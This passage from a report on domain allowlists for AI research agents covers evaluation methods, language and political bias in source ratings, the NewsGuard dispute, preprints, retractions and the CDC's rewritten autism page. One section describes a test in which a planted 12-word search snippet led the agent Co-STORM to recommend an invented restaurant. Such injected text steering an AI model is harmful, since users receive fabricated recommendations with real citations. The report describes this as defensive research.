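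That estimate can be wrong in either direction, so the agent also has to run again with the list in force. It might find an approved page that it never needed in the open run, or miss one because a blog it can no longer read would have led it there. Filtering the old log can't capture these changes because, as *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) explains, early evidence affects an agent's later queries, which documents it chooses and when it stops.

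A replay with search turned off can still help explain a difference. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), researchers reconstructed an agent's recorded conversation, changed one feature of the search results and checked that everything else was identical. A designer could likewise remove the off-list pages from the record and have the model write the answer again. If that answer is still good but the fresh run fails, the cause is either how the agent searched under the list or ordinary variation between runs.

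The results for each question then fall into a few patterns:

| Open run | Run with the list | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable source | Adequate on-list source | No question loss, even if many pages disappeared |
| Reliable source | Agent declines | Question loss |
| Reliable source | Answer without adequate support | Question loss, and the reader may not notice |
| Only weak sources | Agent declines | The list prevented a poorly supported answer |
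| No adequate source | Adequate on-list source | The list improved the search |

Each setting needs several runs, because agents don't search the same way every time. If two open runs disagree on 8% of the questions, a similar difference between an open run and a restricted one is weak evidence that the list had an effect. Small question sets also make the estimate imprecise. If the list makes 10 of 100 questions unanswerable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

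Reporting the loss separately for each type of question also helps, because a rate of 10% could mean a few scattered failures or failure on almost every question about recent events. In the second case, the designer could keep the list for established subjects and let the agent search more widely for news.

The designer can also use the saved pages to see which domains missing from the list held decisive evidence, and consider adding them. The designer then needs to test the revised list on new questions, because it will do well on the ones used to fix it.

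## Bias toward established and English-language sources

A source list can have little effect on how many questions an agent can answer overall, yet leave it unable to answer most questions about Kenyan politics or Polish employment law. Critics say these lists favor English-language sources, large institutions and one political side. Researchers can test the first two claims by counting the sites nobody has rated, and the evidence for both is good. The political claim is harder to settle because someone would first have to measure each outlet's reliability without using the disputed ratings.

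### English lists and other languages

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have made some of the few public source lists in languages other than English. On the English edition, they discuss websites that come up often and label them on a "perennial sources list", from generally reliable down to blacklisted. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found that only 12 language editions had such a list in May 2023. Editors were actively maintaining six of them: English, Russian, French, Persian, Swedish and Chinese. The Persian list held just 14 sources, and the French one gave no explicit reliability labels.

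For the other four, the researchers measured how many articles cite at least one listed site:

| Wikipedia edition | Domains on its own list | Articles citing a site on its own list | Articles citing a site on the English list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,156 | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 211 | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Russian | 60 | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| Swedish | 51 | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The English list covers about half as large a share of articles in Chinese and Russian as in English, and about a tenth as large a share in Swedish. All the percentages are low partly because an article with no web citations counts as uncovered, so the fair comparison is with 22.9%, not 100%.

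The English list covers more articles than the local list in all three of the other editions, so replacing it with the Russian list would reduce coverage even of Russian articles. A designer would do better to combine the lists, because they contain mostly different sites. Only 9 of the 60 Russian entries and 37 of the 211 Chinese entries also appear on the English list.

Bias toward English-language sources makes allowlists too strict and blocklists too lenient for sites in other languages. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) used a March 2023 copy of English Wikipedia's source list, which had 184 generally reliable domains and 872 that editors had blacklisted, deprecated or called generally unreliable. An allowlist of the 184 would probably exclude nearly every good newspaper in Lithuanian or Swahili. A blocklist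 of the 872 would admit those newspapers, but also bad Lithuanian and Swahili sites that English Wikipedia's editors have never discussed.

Wikipedia editors in different languages treat the same sites differently. The English edition blacklists the Russian online newspaper lenta.ru, but Russian Wikipedia often cites it. Chinese Wikipedia often cites huanqiu.com, a tabloid backed by the Chinese Communist Party, though English-language editors consider the site untrustworthy. A government can influence which sources seem normal in its own country, so these differences are not simply English bias.

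English Wikipedia's source ratings can also protect readers in other languages, because bad sources seem to spread through translation. Baigutanova and colleagues found that blacklisted and deprecated sites cited in an English article were more likely than reliable ones to appear in other language versions of the same article. Of the Uzbek articles that cite such sites, 73% began as translations.

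Commercial ratings also cover some countries poorly. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter/X, notes that NewsGuard mostly rates outlets in North America and Western Europe. The most shared unrated sites included several genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), which covers news results in Brazil, the UK and the US, leaves Brazil out of its quality analysis because most Brazilian sources had no score.

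### What AI systems cite in 13 languages

*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) analyzed 167,551 citations from AI answers in 13 languages about 128 brands from 12 home markets. In the main dataset, which covers 12 of the languages, Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11, with shares from 3.7% in Polish to 5.7% in Finnish. In Lithuanian, vz.lt, which hosts a business newspaper and other services, led with 4.4%. In a separate Polish dataset, YouTube came first, and four recruitment sites together received 637 citations, compared with 297 for Polish Wikipedia.

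No site dominates in any of the 12 languages, so a short allowlist would exclude most of what these systems cite. The 3,863 most cited domains account for 80% of the 131,514 citations in the main dataset, but OpenAI's filter accepts 100 domains. A blocklist that includes Wikipedia, like the one in OpenAI's semaglutide example, would remove the most cited site in nearly every language.

These results may not carry over to other subjects, because every question was about brands. Żatuchin did not check whether the cited pages were reliable. He cautions that the differences between languages may come from the choice of brands, the prompts or the systems' settings. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools to track brands in AI answers.

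*The Language Blind Spot* (2026) gives another reason to test agents in more than one language. Across 35,640 answers about 66 brands, leading local firms' share of recommendations rose by 0.80 when questions were asked in the brand's home language, but multinationals' share rose by only 0.15. A designer who tests a list only with English questions could therefore miss much of what local users would see.

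The best evidence may be in a different language from the question. Much medical research is published in English, so an English-language allowlist might do little harm to the answer to a question asked in Finnish about semaglutide. The bias does the most damage on local law, politics and business, where the original documents and the closest reporting are usually in the local language.

### New outlets, small papers and independent experts

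A list based on reputation favors established sites. Raters need past work to judge, which a new outlet lacks, and they have good reason to start with the most visited sites. A rater that covers only news organizations may never consider an expert's personal site. The *North Shore Leader* and erdosproblems.com were both excellent sources, but neither was an obvious candidate for a list.

Studies of news ratings show that small outlets are the most likely to be unrated. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* found scores for only 40.9% of the 3,082 UK and US sources in its data, although the scored sources supplied 71.6% of the results. The sources that appeared least often tended to lack scores. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which used the same set of ratings, 71.5% of the cited news domains had a score, and they received 80.8% of the news citations. If a designer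 treated a missing score as a failing one, an agent would lose more than a quarter of those news domains without anyone having found fault with them.

Prominent outlets may still deserve their advantage. In the Google study, the few outlets that supplied half of the results had median quality scores of 0.78 in the UK and 0.83 in the US, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other outlets had medians of 0.70 and 0.71. However, this comparison leaves out the many small outlets without a score. After accounting for popularity, the study found no relationship between an outlet's quality score and how often it appeared.

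AI search engines offer another test of whether popular sites are more credible. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines cited fewer pages per answer, but 37% of the domains in the study appeared only in their results.

The researchers measured popularity with Tranco ranks, where a lower number means a more popular site. The median rank was 746 for Google and 2,412 for Bing, compared with 3,805 for Gemini and 3,912 for Copilot. ChatGPT cited the most popular sites, with a median of 713. The medians for Perplexity and Google's AI Mode fall between those of Google and Bing, so it is too strong to claim, as the paper does, that every AI engine except ChatGPT tends to return less popular sites than traditional search does.

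In one study, the popularity of cited sites didn't predict their credibility, based on scores from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news sources. ChatGPT cited the most popular sites and Gemini some of the least popular, but both tools' sources scored lower for credibility than Google's and Bing's.

These scores are crude, however. Wikipedia made up almost a third of the rated citations and has a mediocre MBFC score, so frequent citations of it make an engine look less credible. Bing came first partly because 28% of its rated domains were bing.com, which scores well. The study gives no support to judging reliability by popularity, but it also doesn't show that obscure sites are as good as famous ones.

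### When the established sources are wrong

An allowlist of respected institutions can also exclude early findings that contradict them. In March 2020, the World Health Organization stated on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed a commentary in a medical journal arguing that the virus could spread through the air, and WHO later accepted that it does. An agent allowed to cite only health agencies that spring could have repeated the error and cited a source that fully supported it. Adding medical journals to the allowlist would have let the agent cite the commentary, but only once it was published.

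Most dissent doesn't turn out to be right, and the early pandemic also produced many false claims that contradicted official advice. Defenders of lists can fairly argue that an agent on the open web would have had trouble telling the aerosol scientists from the cranks. But the agent could have described the dispute without deciding who was right, as with the unconfirmed pneumonia reports from Tucumán.

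### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria and sells the results to advertisers, consumers and AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). The criteria include whether a site publishes false material, corrects errors and separates news from opinion.

Conservative critics say NewsGuard's scores favor liberal outlets. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reports that liberal outlets score an average of 25 points higher than right-leaning ones. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, objects that NewsGuard scores China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as high as the conservative network Newsmax. Sibarium also notes that NewsGuard cofounder Steven Brill suggested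 in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax. Prosecutors later used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's 2024 trial.

NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that Fox News has at times scored higher than the former MSNBC (WTOP News, *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood*, 2026). In a petition to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), NewsGuard (2026) says that the left-wing site Consortium News also accused it of bias and sued it for defamation, and that a court dismissed the case.

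None of these arguments is conclusive. A 25-point gap could reflect biased raters or a real difference in how the outlets work, and a few counterexamples can't rule out a general tendency. The China Daily comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Newsmax scored 20 in March 2026, and a site could score twice that and still be excluded, because NewsGuard considers any score below 60 a failure to meet basic standards.

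*Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) also criticizes NewsGuard for leaving political alignment out of its criteria, though ordinary users and experts often consider it when they judge a site's reliability. The paper warns that ignoring alignment could help some actors spread propaganda. But a rater who considered alignment would face even more accusations of political bias.

The dispute has also involved the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes a sweeping demand for documents that the agency sent NewsGuard in May 2025. In September, the FTC (2025) approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG, on the condition that Omnicom not withhold advertising from publishers over their politics unless a client expressly asks. NewsGuard says this condition effectively bars Omnicom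 from using its ratings. In February 2026, NewsGuard sued the FTC, accusing the agency of retaliating against protected speech.

The FTC describes its actions as antitrust enforcement. In April 2026 it alleged that the largest advertising agencies had colluded on common standards against "misinformation", and that firms such as NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index had used the label to cut off revenue to disfavored political viewpoints. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled, and the FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records. The FTC has since reached a similar settlement with Havas, so all six of the largest agencies are now under such orders.

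A federal judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, appeals judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC's actions had caused (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

The orders apply to advertising agencies, so they don't stop an AI developer from buying NewsGuard's ratings. But a developer who bases a list on those ratings relies on a company that says it has already lost business because of the government's actions.

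### Why agreement among raters doesn't rule out bias

Different raters of news sites tend to agree, which suggests that NewsGuard's ratings are not merely its founders' opinions. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, including those from NewsGuard, MBFC, Ad Fontes Media and a group of professional fact-checkers. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The researchers also combined the ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 domains, which captured 68% of the variation in the data. They left NewsGuard out of the published version because of its licensing terms, but including it barely changed the results.

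The raters agree more about which outlets are better than about which are good enough. These are some of the original scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

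An allowlist with a minimum score of 0.60 would admit Fox News if it used Ad Fontes ratings, but not if it used ratings from MBFC or the fact-checkers. NewsGuard gave Fox News 0.57, so applying NewsGuard's cutoff would have excluded one of the most important sources on what American conservatives were arguing. The fact-checkers rated the left-wing sites Common Dreams and Raw Story lower than Newsmax, which is hard to explain if those raters simply favored the left.

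This agreement makes it unlikely that the ratings are arbitrary, but it can't exclude a bias that all the raters share. Suppose that rater *i* gives outlet *j* the score

*r*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

where *q* is the outlet's true quality, *b* is a bias common to all raters and *e* is the individual rater's error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between any two raters is

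Var(*q* + *b*) / [Var(*q* + *b*) + Var(*e*)]

where Var means variance, a measure of spread. A high correlation shows that the individual errors are small compared with everything the raters have in common. It can't show how much of that is quality and how much is bias. If every rater took 10 points off conservative outlets, they could still agree perfectly. Averaging their scores would shrink the individual errors but leave the 10 points in place. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias present in all their sources would carry over into their combined score.

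The raters aren't fully independent either. One of the six sets, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, is based on MBFC's ratings, so agreement between those two is weak confirmation. Agreement also depends on what the ratings are for. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that the Iffy index matches Wikipedia's English list only loosely.

Ratings differ by political leaning. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which uses the combined scores from Lin and colleagues, sites with more conservative audiences tended to score lower (*r* = −0.35), with audience leaning accounting for about 12% of the variation in quality scores. *Friends as Sensors* cites earlier research that attributes the lower NewsGuard scores of right-leaning outlets to their editorial practices rather than to biased raters. That explanation is plausible, but biased raters could produce the same correlation.

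An agent's citations can lean to one side even without an allowlist or blocklist. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that the sources from all eight search engines leaned left on average by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) ratings, and 6.4% of Gemini's rated domains were far left. But these findings depend on where MBFC places the center. If its center were too far to the right, a balanced set of sources would appear to lean left.

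A better test would be to have reviewers with different politics check a sample of articles for errors, with the outlets' names removed. If conservative and liberal outlets with similar error rates had different ratings, that would be good evidence of bias. The reviewers could share a bias too, but checking specific factual claims should leave less room for it than judging an outlet as a whole.

### Possible remedies

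One response is to keep a separate list for each language, but most Wikipedia editions haven't managed to maintain one. A small list in another language works better as an addition to the English list than as a replacement. The choice of list also shouldn't depend only on the language of the question, because a question in Polish about a Kenyan election may need Kenyan sources in English or Swahili.

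Software could help small communities decide which sites to review. D'Ignazi and colleagues trained a model to predict the English list's labels from patterns in Wikipedia's editing history, such as how long a citation stays in an article. It scored about 0.80 in the largest editions and 0.65 in medium-sized ones on macro F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, and its results in small editions were uneven. The model is reliable enough to suggest sites for review but not to decide how to label them. Because it learns from English labels, it would also tend to repeat the English edition's judgments.

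Local reviewers can recognize a respected regional newspaper or a party mouthpiece that outsiders would misjudge. The Japanese fact-checking benchmark similarly relied on Japan's domain registry and newspaper association. But local knowledge doesn't guarantee a good list. The Icelandic project left the public broadcaster, RÚV, off its preferred domains, and its web answers at launch never cited RÚV. In countries where the government controls much of the press, local reviewers may also be pressured to approve state media, so the reviewers should include people from outside the country or from the exiled press.

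Published criteria make disputes more specific. An outlet can argue that it does correct its errors, which is easier to check than whether it is "credible". NewsGuard's experience shows that disputes continue even with published criteria, but an appeals process would give outlets a way to correct factual mistakes in their ratings.

Appeals mostly help organizations that know about the list and have the resources to contest it. A small Nigerian newspaper may never learn that an AI company's allowlist excludes it. Anyone should therefore be able to nominate a site, and the list should distinguish sites that reviewers rejected from those that nobody has assessed. An agent that prefers listed sites but may cite others could then judge an unassessed site's pages.

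## Unreliable pages on trusted domains

Research agents cite individual pages, so using any domain list means assuming that each page on a site is as reliable as the site's reputation. This assumption is safest when one institution writes everything on the site and checks it all in the same way. But many trusted sites also carry material from outsiders, or host papers that have passed different levels of review. A reliable page can also change after a maintainer has approved the domain.

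### A site's average and what a search returns

Suppose that staff write 90% of a site's pages and outside contributors write the other 10%. Of the staff pages, 98% are sound, meaning that a reader can rely on them. Of the contributor pages, only 60% are. The share of sound pages on the whole site is:

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.942

A maintainer who checked 100 random pages would find about 94 sound ones and could reasonably approve the domain. But an agent doesn't see random pages. A search engine selects the pages that match a query, and on a niche subject contributors may have written much of what the site has. If half the results are contributor pages, the share of sound pages that the agent sees is:

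0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.79

The site is the same, but 21 of every 100 pages the agent sees are now unsound, up from about 6, and contributors wrote 20 of those 21. If staff have never covered the subject, 40 of every 100 pages the agent sees will be unsound.

These percentages are invented, and half may seem high when contributors write a tenth of the site. That share requires a contributor page to be nine times as likely as a staff page to appear in the results. This would be surprising for a question about interest rates on a business magazine's site, but ordinary for one about insuring beehives, which the magazine's reporters may never have written about.

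A maintainer can get a better estimate by running the searches that users are likely to need and rating the pages that come back. The result may still not justify excluding contributors. In the niche search above, dropping their pages would raise the share of sound pages from 79% to 98%, but it would remove 30 of the 79 sound pages.

### User posts and partner sections

A few added words can make a page on a useful site misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking the research agent Co-STORM about Mexican restaurants near Austin. They added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search snippet the agent saw for a thread in Reddit's Austin food forum, but left the real thread unchanged. Co-STORM's report then described Sol Azteca as highly recommended and cited the thread. Without the added text, the agent had used the same forum to recommend a real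 restaurant. A rule that approves or blocks all of reddit.com would treat both recommendations the same way.

Outsiders also publish on the sites of well-known news organizations, often under commercial arrangements. A newspaper's site can carry a page of product recommendations that the newsroom had little to do with. Search engines have the same problem as list maintainers, because a famous site's reputation can make a page on it rank well.

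Google calls the exploitation of this advantage "site reputation abuse" and announced a policy against it in March 2024. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (Google, 2024) defines the practice as publishing third-party pages on a site to exploit the host's ranking signals. Earlier wording, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Clarified Site Reputation Abuse Policy & Manual Actions*, gave sponsored, advertising and partner pages as examples. Since November 2024, the policy has applied even when the publisher supervises the outside material. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had reviewed numerous cases and concluded that the host's involvement doesn't change who the content comes from.

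Wordtracker's *Google tightens site reputation abuse policy* reports that Google penalized sites including Forbes Advisor and CNN Underscored after the update, though its evidence is secondhand, from posts by the search consultant Glenn Gabe. A penalty also doesn't establish that any page was false, since Google was punishing an unfair ranking advantage rather than inaccuracy. But both sites belong to publishers that many maintainers would approve without looking at their individual sections.

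Google's reviewers penalize violations by hand, and site owners can ask them to reconsider. Separately, Search Engine Land's *Google site reputation abuse policy now includes first-party involvement or oversight* reports that Google's ranking systems may automatically treat a section that differs starkly from the rest of a site as a standalone site. The section then ranks on its own reputation. A list maintainer could similarly approve a newspaper's reporting separately from its shopping guides.

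Google's experience also suggests that this is hard to automate. As of November 2024 it still enforced the policy only by hand, and it stressed that plenty of third-party content is legitimate. Agents that search through Google can benefit from its penalties, but an allowlist may weaken that benefit. A penalized page normally falls below pages from other sites. If the allowlist excludes most of those sites, the page may return to the top of the results.

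### Republished articles and press releases

On many sites, the domain identifies an article's distributor, not its author. Powers Health, a hospital group, republished HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) on its website. The HealthDay original relays reporting by the *New York Times*. An agent that cites the hospital group's copy makes a wire story look like the judgment of a medical institution. If the agent cites all three versions, the reader sees three sources for what may be one newspaper's reporting.

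Press releases spread in a similar way. On November 20, 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics released a statement from its president about the same changes to the CDC's website, and Patient Care Online (2025), a trade publication for doctors, reproduced it. In the statement, the president accuses the agency of promoting false information and refers to independent research in seven countries. The statement is the best source for the academy's position, but an agent should use it only to find the research, then cite the studies themselves.

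The same distinction applies to companies. If a report states that Novo Nordisk announced a trial result, a price or a new factory, the company's press release is the right source, and a journalist's summary is usually worse. The release can't establish that a drug works as well as the company suggests, because the company chose which results to emphasize. To support that claim, the agent needs the trial's published paper, or at least its registry entry. An allowlist of news sites would admit the republished release but exclude the paper.

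Sponsored articles are acceptable evidence only of what the sponsor sells and how the sponsor describes it, and only if the report identifies them as advertising.

### Preprints stored beside reviewed papers

PubMed and PubMed Central (PMC) contain journal articles and some preprints, which are research papers made public before peer review. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs both, began adding preprints in June 2020, starting with COVID-19 research supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to the library's *NIH Preprint Pilot*, the second phase of the pilot covers preprints on any subject if they have direct NIH support or an NIH author and appeared on one of four servers from January 2023 onward.

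OpenAI's sample allowlist for semaglutide includes PubMed, so it admits unreviewed papers. A path rule can't separate these from reviewed papers, because a PubMed record's address contains only an identification number after the domain.

The library marks preprints clearly. Each preprint's record carries a warning that no journal has yet peer reviewed the paper, and the word "Preprint" appears in the citation and in the search results. PubMed users can also apply the "Exclude Preprints" filter described in the National Library of Medicine's *Next Phase of the NIH Preprint Pilot Launching Soon* (2023). That filter only works in PubMed's own search, so an agent that reaches PubMed through a general search engine has to read the label on the record or request the publication type through the library's API.

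The library's evaluation of the first phase gives some reason not to exclude preprints altogether. *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot* (Funk, Zayas-Cabán and Beck, 2024), itself a preprint stored in PMC, followed the 3,332 preprints that the library added in two years. By December 2022, the library had linked about three quarters of them (2,512) to a reviewed version. Authors or servers had withdrawn only one, and journals had retracted none of those they published. Among nearly 800 preprints examined after the first year, those linked to an article had appeared an average of 100 days before the article did.

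These preprints may be better than most, because NIH had already selected the research for funding or employed its authors. A low retraction count after two years is also weak evidence of quality, since journals can take much longer to retract a paper. Still, a ban on preprints would often delay an agent's access to new research by about three months. It would also exclude the quarter of these preprints without a linked journal version, some of which may have been under review or published without the library finding the match.

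A preprint is the right source when it contains the evidence and no reviewed version exists yet, as long as the report labels it as unreviewed. Once a reviewed version appears, the agent should normally cite that instead, because results and conclusions can change during review. PMC helps by linking the two versions.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement of work it had reviewed and published. The paper usually remains on the journal's site, so an agent whose allowlist includes that domain can still find it.

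Researchers continue to cite retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) randomly sampled 400 papers from about 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, contained 397 of them, and 212 of those (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper had 637 of the 2,210 in total. A late citation isn't necessarily an error, because its author may be discussing the retraction. The study tried to measure how the citing works used the retracted papers, but its method failed its own accuracy check.

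Trusted sites can also host documents that repeat retracted findings. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) mentions earlier research that found retracted work in public policy documents. An agent could therefore avoid the retracted paper but still repeat its result from a government report.

What a model learned in training offers little protection against citing retracted papers. In the same study of training data, the researchers searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, for 38,422 retracted ones and estimated that it contains about a third of them. For 79% of those they checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models mostly answered that a paper had not been retracted. They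 were wrong about 82% to 88% of the retracted papers, and raised only 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound papers when given titles and abstracts.

Web access and specialist collections don't guarantee a better result. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) gave nine free AI tools five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers. The tasks included giving an overview of the topic, summarizing the paper, and stating whether and why a journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 completed all five tasks correctly for eight papers. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't complete all five correctly for any paper. Retracted papers appeared without a warning in two of Microsoft Copilot's 15 topic overviews and eight of SciSpace's, the lowest and highest counts among the nine tools.

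The tests date from the summer of 2025, and newer tools may do better. The scoring was also strict, since a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. But the research tools' failure is a warning about curated collections. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools rely on stored databases that aren't updated promptly when a paper's status changes. A maintainer who chooses only reputable journals can still give the agent papers that those journals have retracted.

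A retracted paper remains the right source only for documenting what its authors originally claimed, and citing it in a report for the general public requires an explicit warning. Yuanxi Fu, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, makes this argument in an *MIT Technology Review* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

### A rewritten page at the CDC

Until November 2025, an agent restricted to US health agencies would have found a clear answer to whether vaccines cause autism. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, in a copy printed on August 7 of that year, stated that studies had shown no link. It cited a 2013 CDC study which found that children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances in vaccines that make the body produce antibodies.

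On November 19 the CDC replaced the text at the same address. *Autism and Vaccines* now states as its first key point that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency presents this as a correction required by the Data Quality Act, which covers the quality of information that federal agencies publish.

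The new text would be hard for an automated check to catch, because it has references and quotes real reviews. For example, a 2012 Institute of Medicine review did find the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link between autism and one group of vaccines, including the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. The problem is how the agency uses such findings. No set of studies can exclude every conceivable effect, so a link can be "not ruled out" even when the evidence against it is very strong. The agency also dropped the 2013 antigen study and the research on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that an earlier Institute of Medicine review had largely cleared. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the agency acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association, then disputes the underlying studies.

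Autism researchers objected strongly to the CDC page. *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (The Transmitter, 2025) quotes the psychiatrist Eric Fombonne, who accused the page's authors of cherry-picking data and relying on fringe studies with poor methods.

Politics also influenced the wording. The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk. According to KFF Health News, the accompanying note said the heading remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, who had voted to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s nomination as health secretary after receiving assurances about vaccine policy. In July 2026 the CDC replaced that note with a sentence about continuing research. Cassidy, who still considers the page wrong, described the change as a sign of good faith from an agency seeking his support for its nominee for director,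 according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026).

Because the heading and the text conflict, an agent could reach opposite conclusions depending on which part of the page appears in a search snippet. Either way, it could support its claim with a citation from an approved government domain.

The page had agreed with the evidence before it was changed to contradict it, and anyone who had vetted the site earlier in 2025 would have had no reason to expect the change. The World Health Organization's early error about airborne COVID-19 was a different kind of failure, because the organization was slow to accept new evidence.

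Removing cdc.gov from an allowlist would also exclude its reliable pages. Researchers interviewed by The Transmitter disagree about how far to distrust the agency. Maureen Durkin, who studies population health, considers most of its other information on autism accurate and helpful, while the psychiatry professor David Mandell thinks the public can no longer trust what it publishes. A more limited response is to require medical claims to have a second source, from an institution that the same government doesn't control. An agent can also compare the page with an earlier copy and, if the conclusion has reversed, look for new research that would justify the change.

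The current page is still the right source for a report on what the US government tells parents about vaccines.

### Sound pages on unlisted sites

The copy of the CDC's earlier text comes from aucd.org, the website of the Association of University Centers on Disabilities. An allowlist of government health agencies would exclude that copy and admit the version that replaced it. It would also exclude Science-Based Medicine, a blog where doctors and scientists examine medical claims. One of the blog's posts explained the asterisk and the agreement behind it. Seo and colleagues' table of suitable source types would exclude the blog too.

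Search selection can also work in favor of an unlisted site. Anyone can start a newsletter on Substack, so a random page there deserves little trust. But a search about how research tools handle retracted papers is likely to find someone with a special interest in the question, such as Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*. Tay entered a retracted paper's title as a question in eight tools and reported which ones flagged the retraction. Tay followed up with a less publicized paper and considered another blind spot, retracted papers that users upload themselves. A designer choosing a research tool would want to know this, but a blocklist entry for substack.com would exclude it.

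An agent should still be more careful with a page like this than with a reviewed study. It can check who wrote the post, whether the post describes its method and whether the linked evidence supports it. When a blog discusses a document, the agent can often cite the document too. For example, a reader can verify what Science-Based Medicine reports about the CDC's page by comparing dated copies of that page.

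### Repairs that work on individual pages

Path rules are the simplest fix when a publisher keeps outside material in a separate directory. Forbes Advisor is under forbes.com/advisor, so a path rule can block it and leave the magazine's reporting available. The rule has to apply to both searching and fetching, and some fetch tools ignore paths. Path rules can't help when staff and contributors share a directory, when URLs identify pages only by number, as on PubMed, or when an owner rewrites a page without moving it.

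Labeling each page is more flexible. A program could mark a page as a staff article, an opinion column, an advertisement, a preprint or a retracted paper before the agent uses it. The high agreement between Seo and colleagues' classifier and human annotators suggests that a small model can do much of this labeling. Their categories would need to be finer, though, because they give all research papers the same label, whether preprint, reviewed or retracted.

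Looking up a paper's retraction status in a database is better than asking a model. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers it contained. Few lookups would be needed, since research papers made up only 8.8% of the citations in the data from Seo and colleagues. The main uncertainty is about recent retractions, because every paper in the OpenAlex sample had been retracted for at least two years. PubMed also depends on publishers, since the National Library of Medicine uses information published by the journal to link an article to its retraction notice.

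A notice on a page helps only if it reaches the model. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test in which the research tool Consensus returned a retracted article with no warning, although the publisher's page it linked to had one. Elicit, another research tool, also omitted the retraction from its summary, even though the word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the plain-text version of the paper. An agent that cites directly from search results could make the same mistake. Designers should therefore have the agent open a page before citing it, and check that the text-extraction software keeps banners, bylines and sponsorship labels. A missing sponsorship label is weak evidence that a page is unsponsored, because labeling depends on the publisher's honesty. Google also doesn't take a site's own account of how it produced its content at face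 value.

Tracing a press release to its study takes more work, because the agent has to identify the study, open it, compare its results with the release and check whether it is a preprint or has been retracted. If the results match, the report can cite the study for the finding and the release for the announcement. If the allowlist excludes the journal, the agent cannot open the study. It should then attribute the claim to the organization that made it and tell the reader that it could not check the study.

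## The work of building and updating a list

Checks on individual pages limit the harm from bad pages on trusted sites, but someone still has to decide which sites to trust and notice when those sites change. English Wikipedia's perennial sources list is a well-documented example of this work. Volunteer editors started it in 2018, and anyone can read the debates behind its ratings. But they wrote it for an encyclopedia, and a designer who copies it into an agent's filter will exclude some very good sources.

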